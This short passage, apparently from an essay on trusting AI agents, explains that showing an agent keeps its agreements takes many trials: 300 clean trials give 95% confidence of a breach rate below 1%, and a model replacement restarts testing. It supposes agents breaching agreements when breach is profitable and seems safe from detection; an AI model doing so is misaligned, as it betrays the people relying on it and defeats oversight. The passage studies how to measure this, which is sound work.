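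Showing that an agent follows a firm rule also takes many trials. If an agent keeps its agreements in 300 out of 300 trials where breach is profitable and apparently safe, we can be 95% confident that its breach rate in those conditions is below 1%. If its owner then replaces the model, the trials have to start again.
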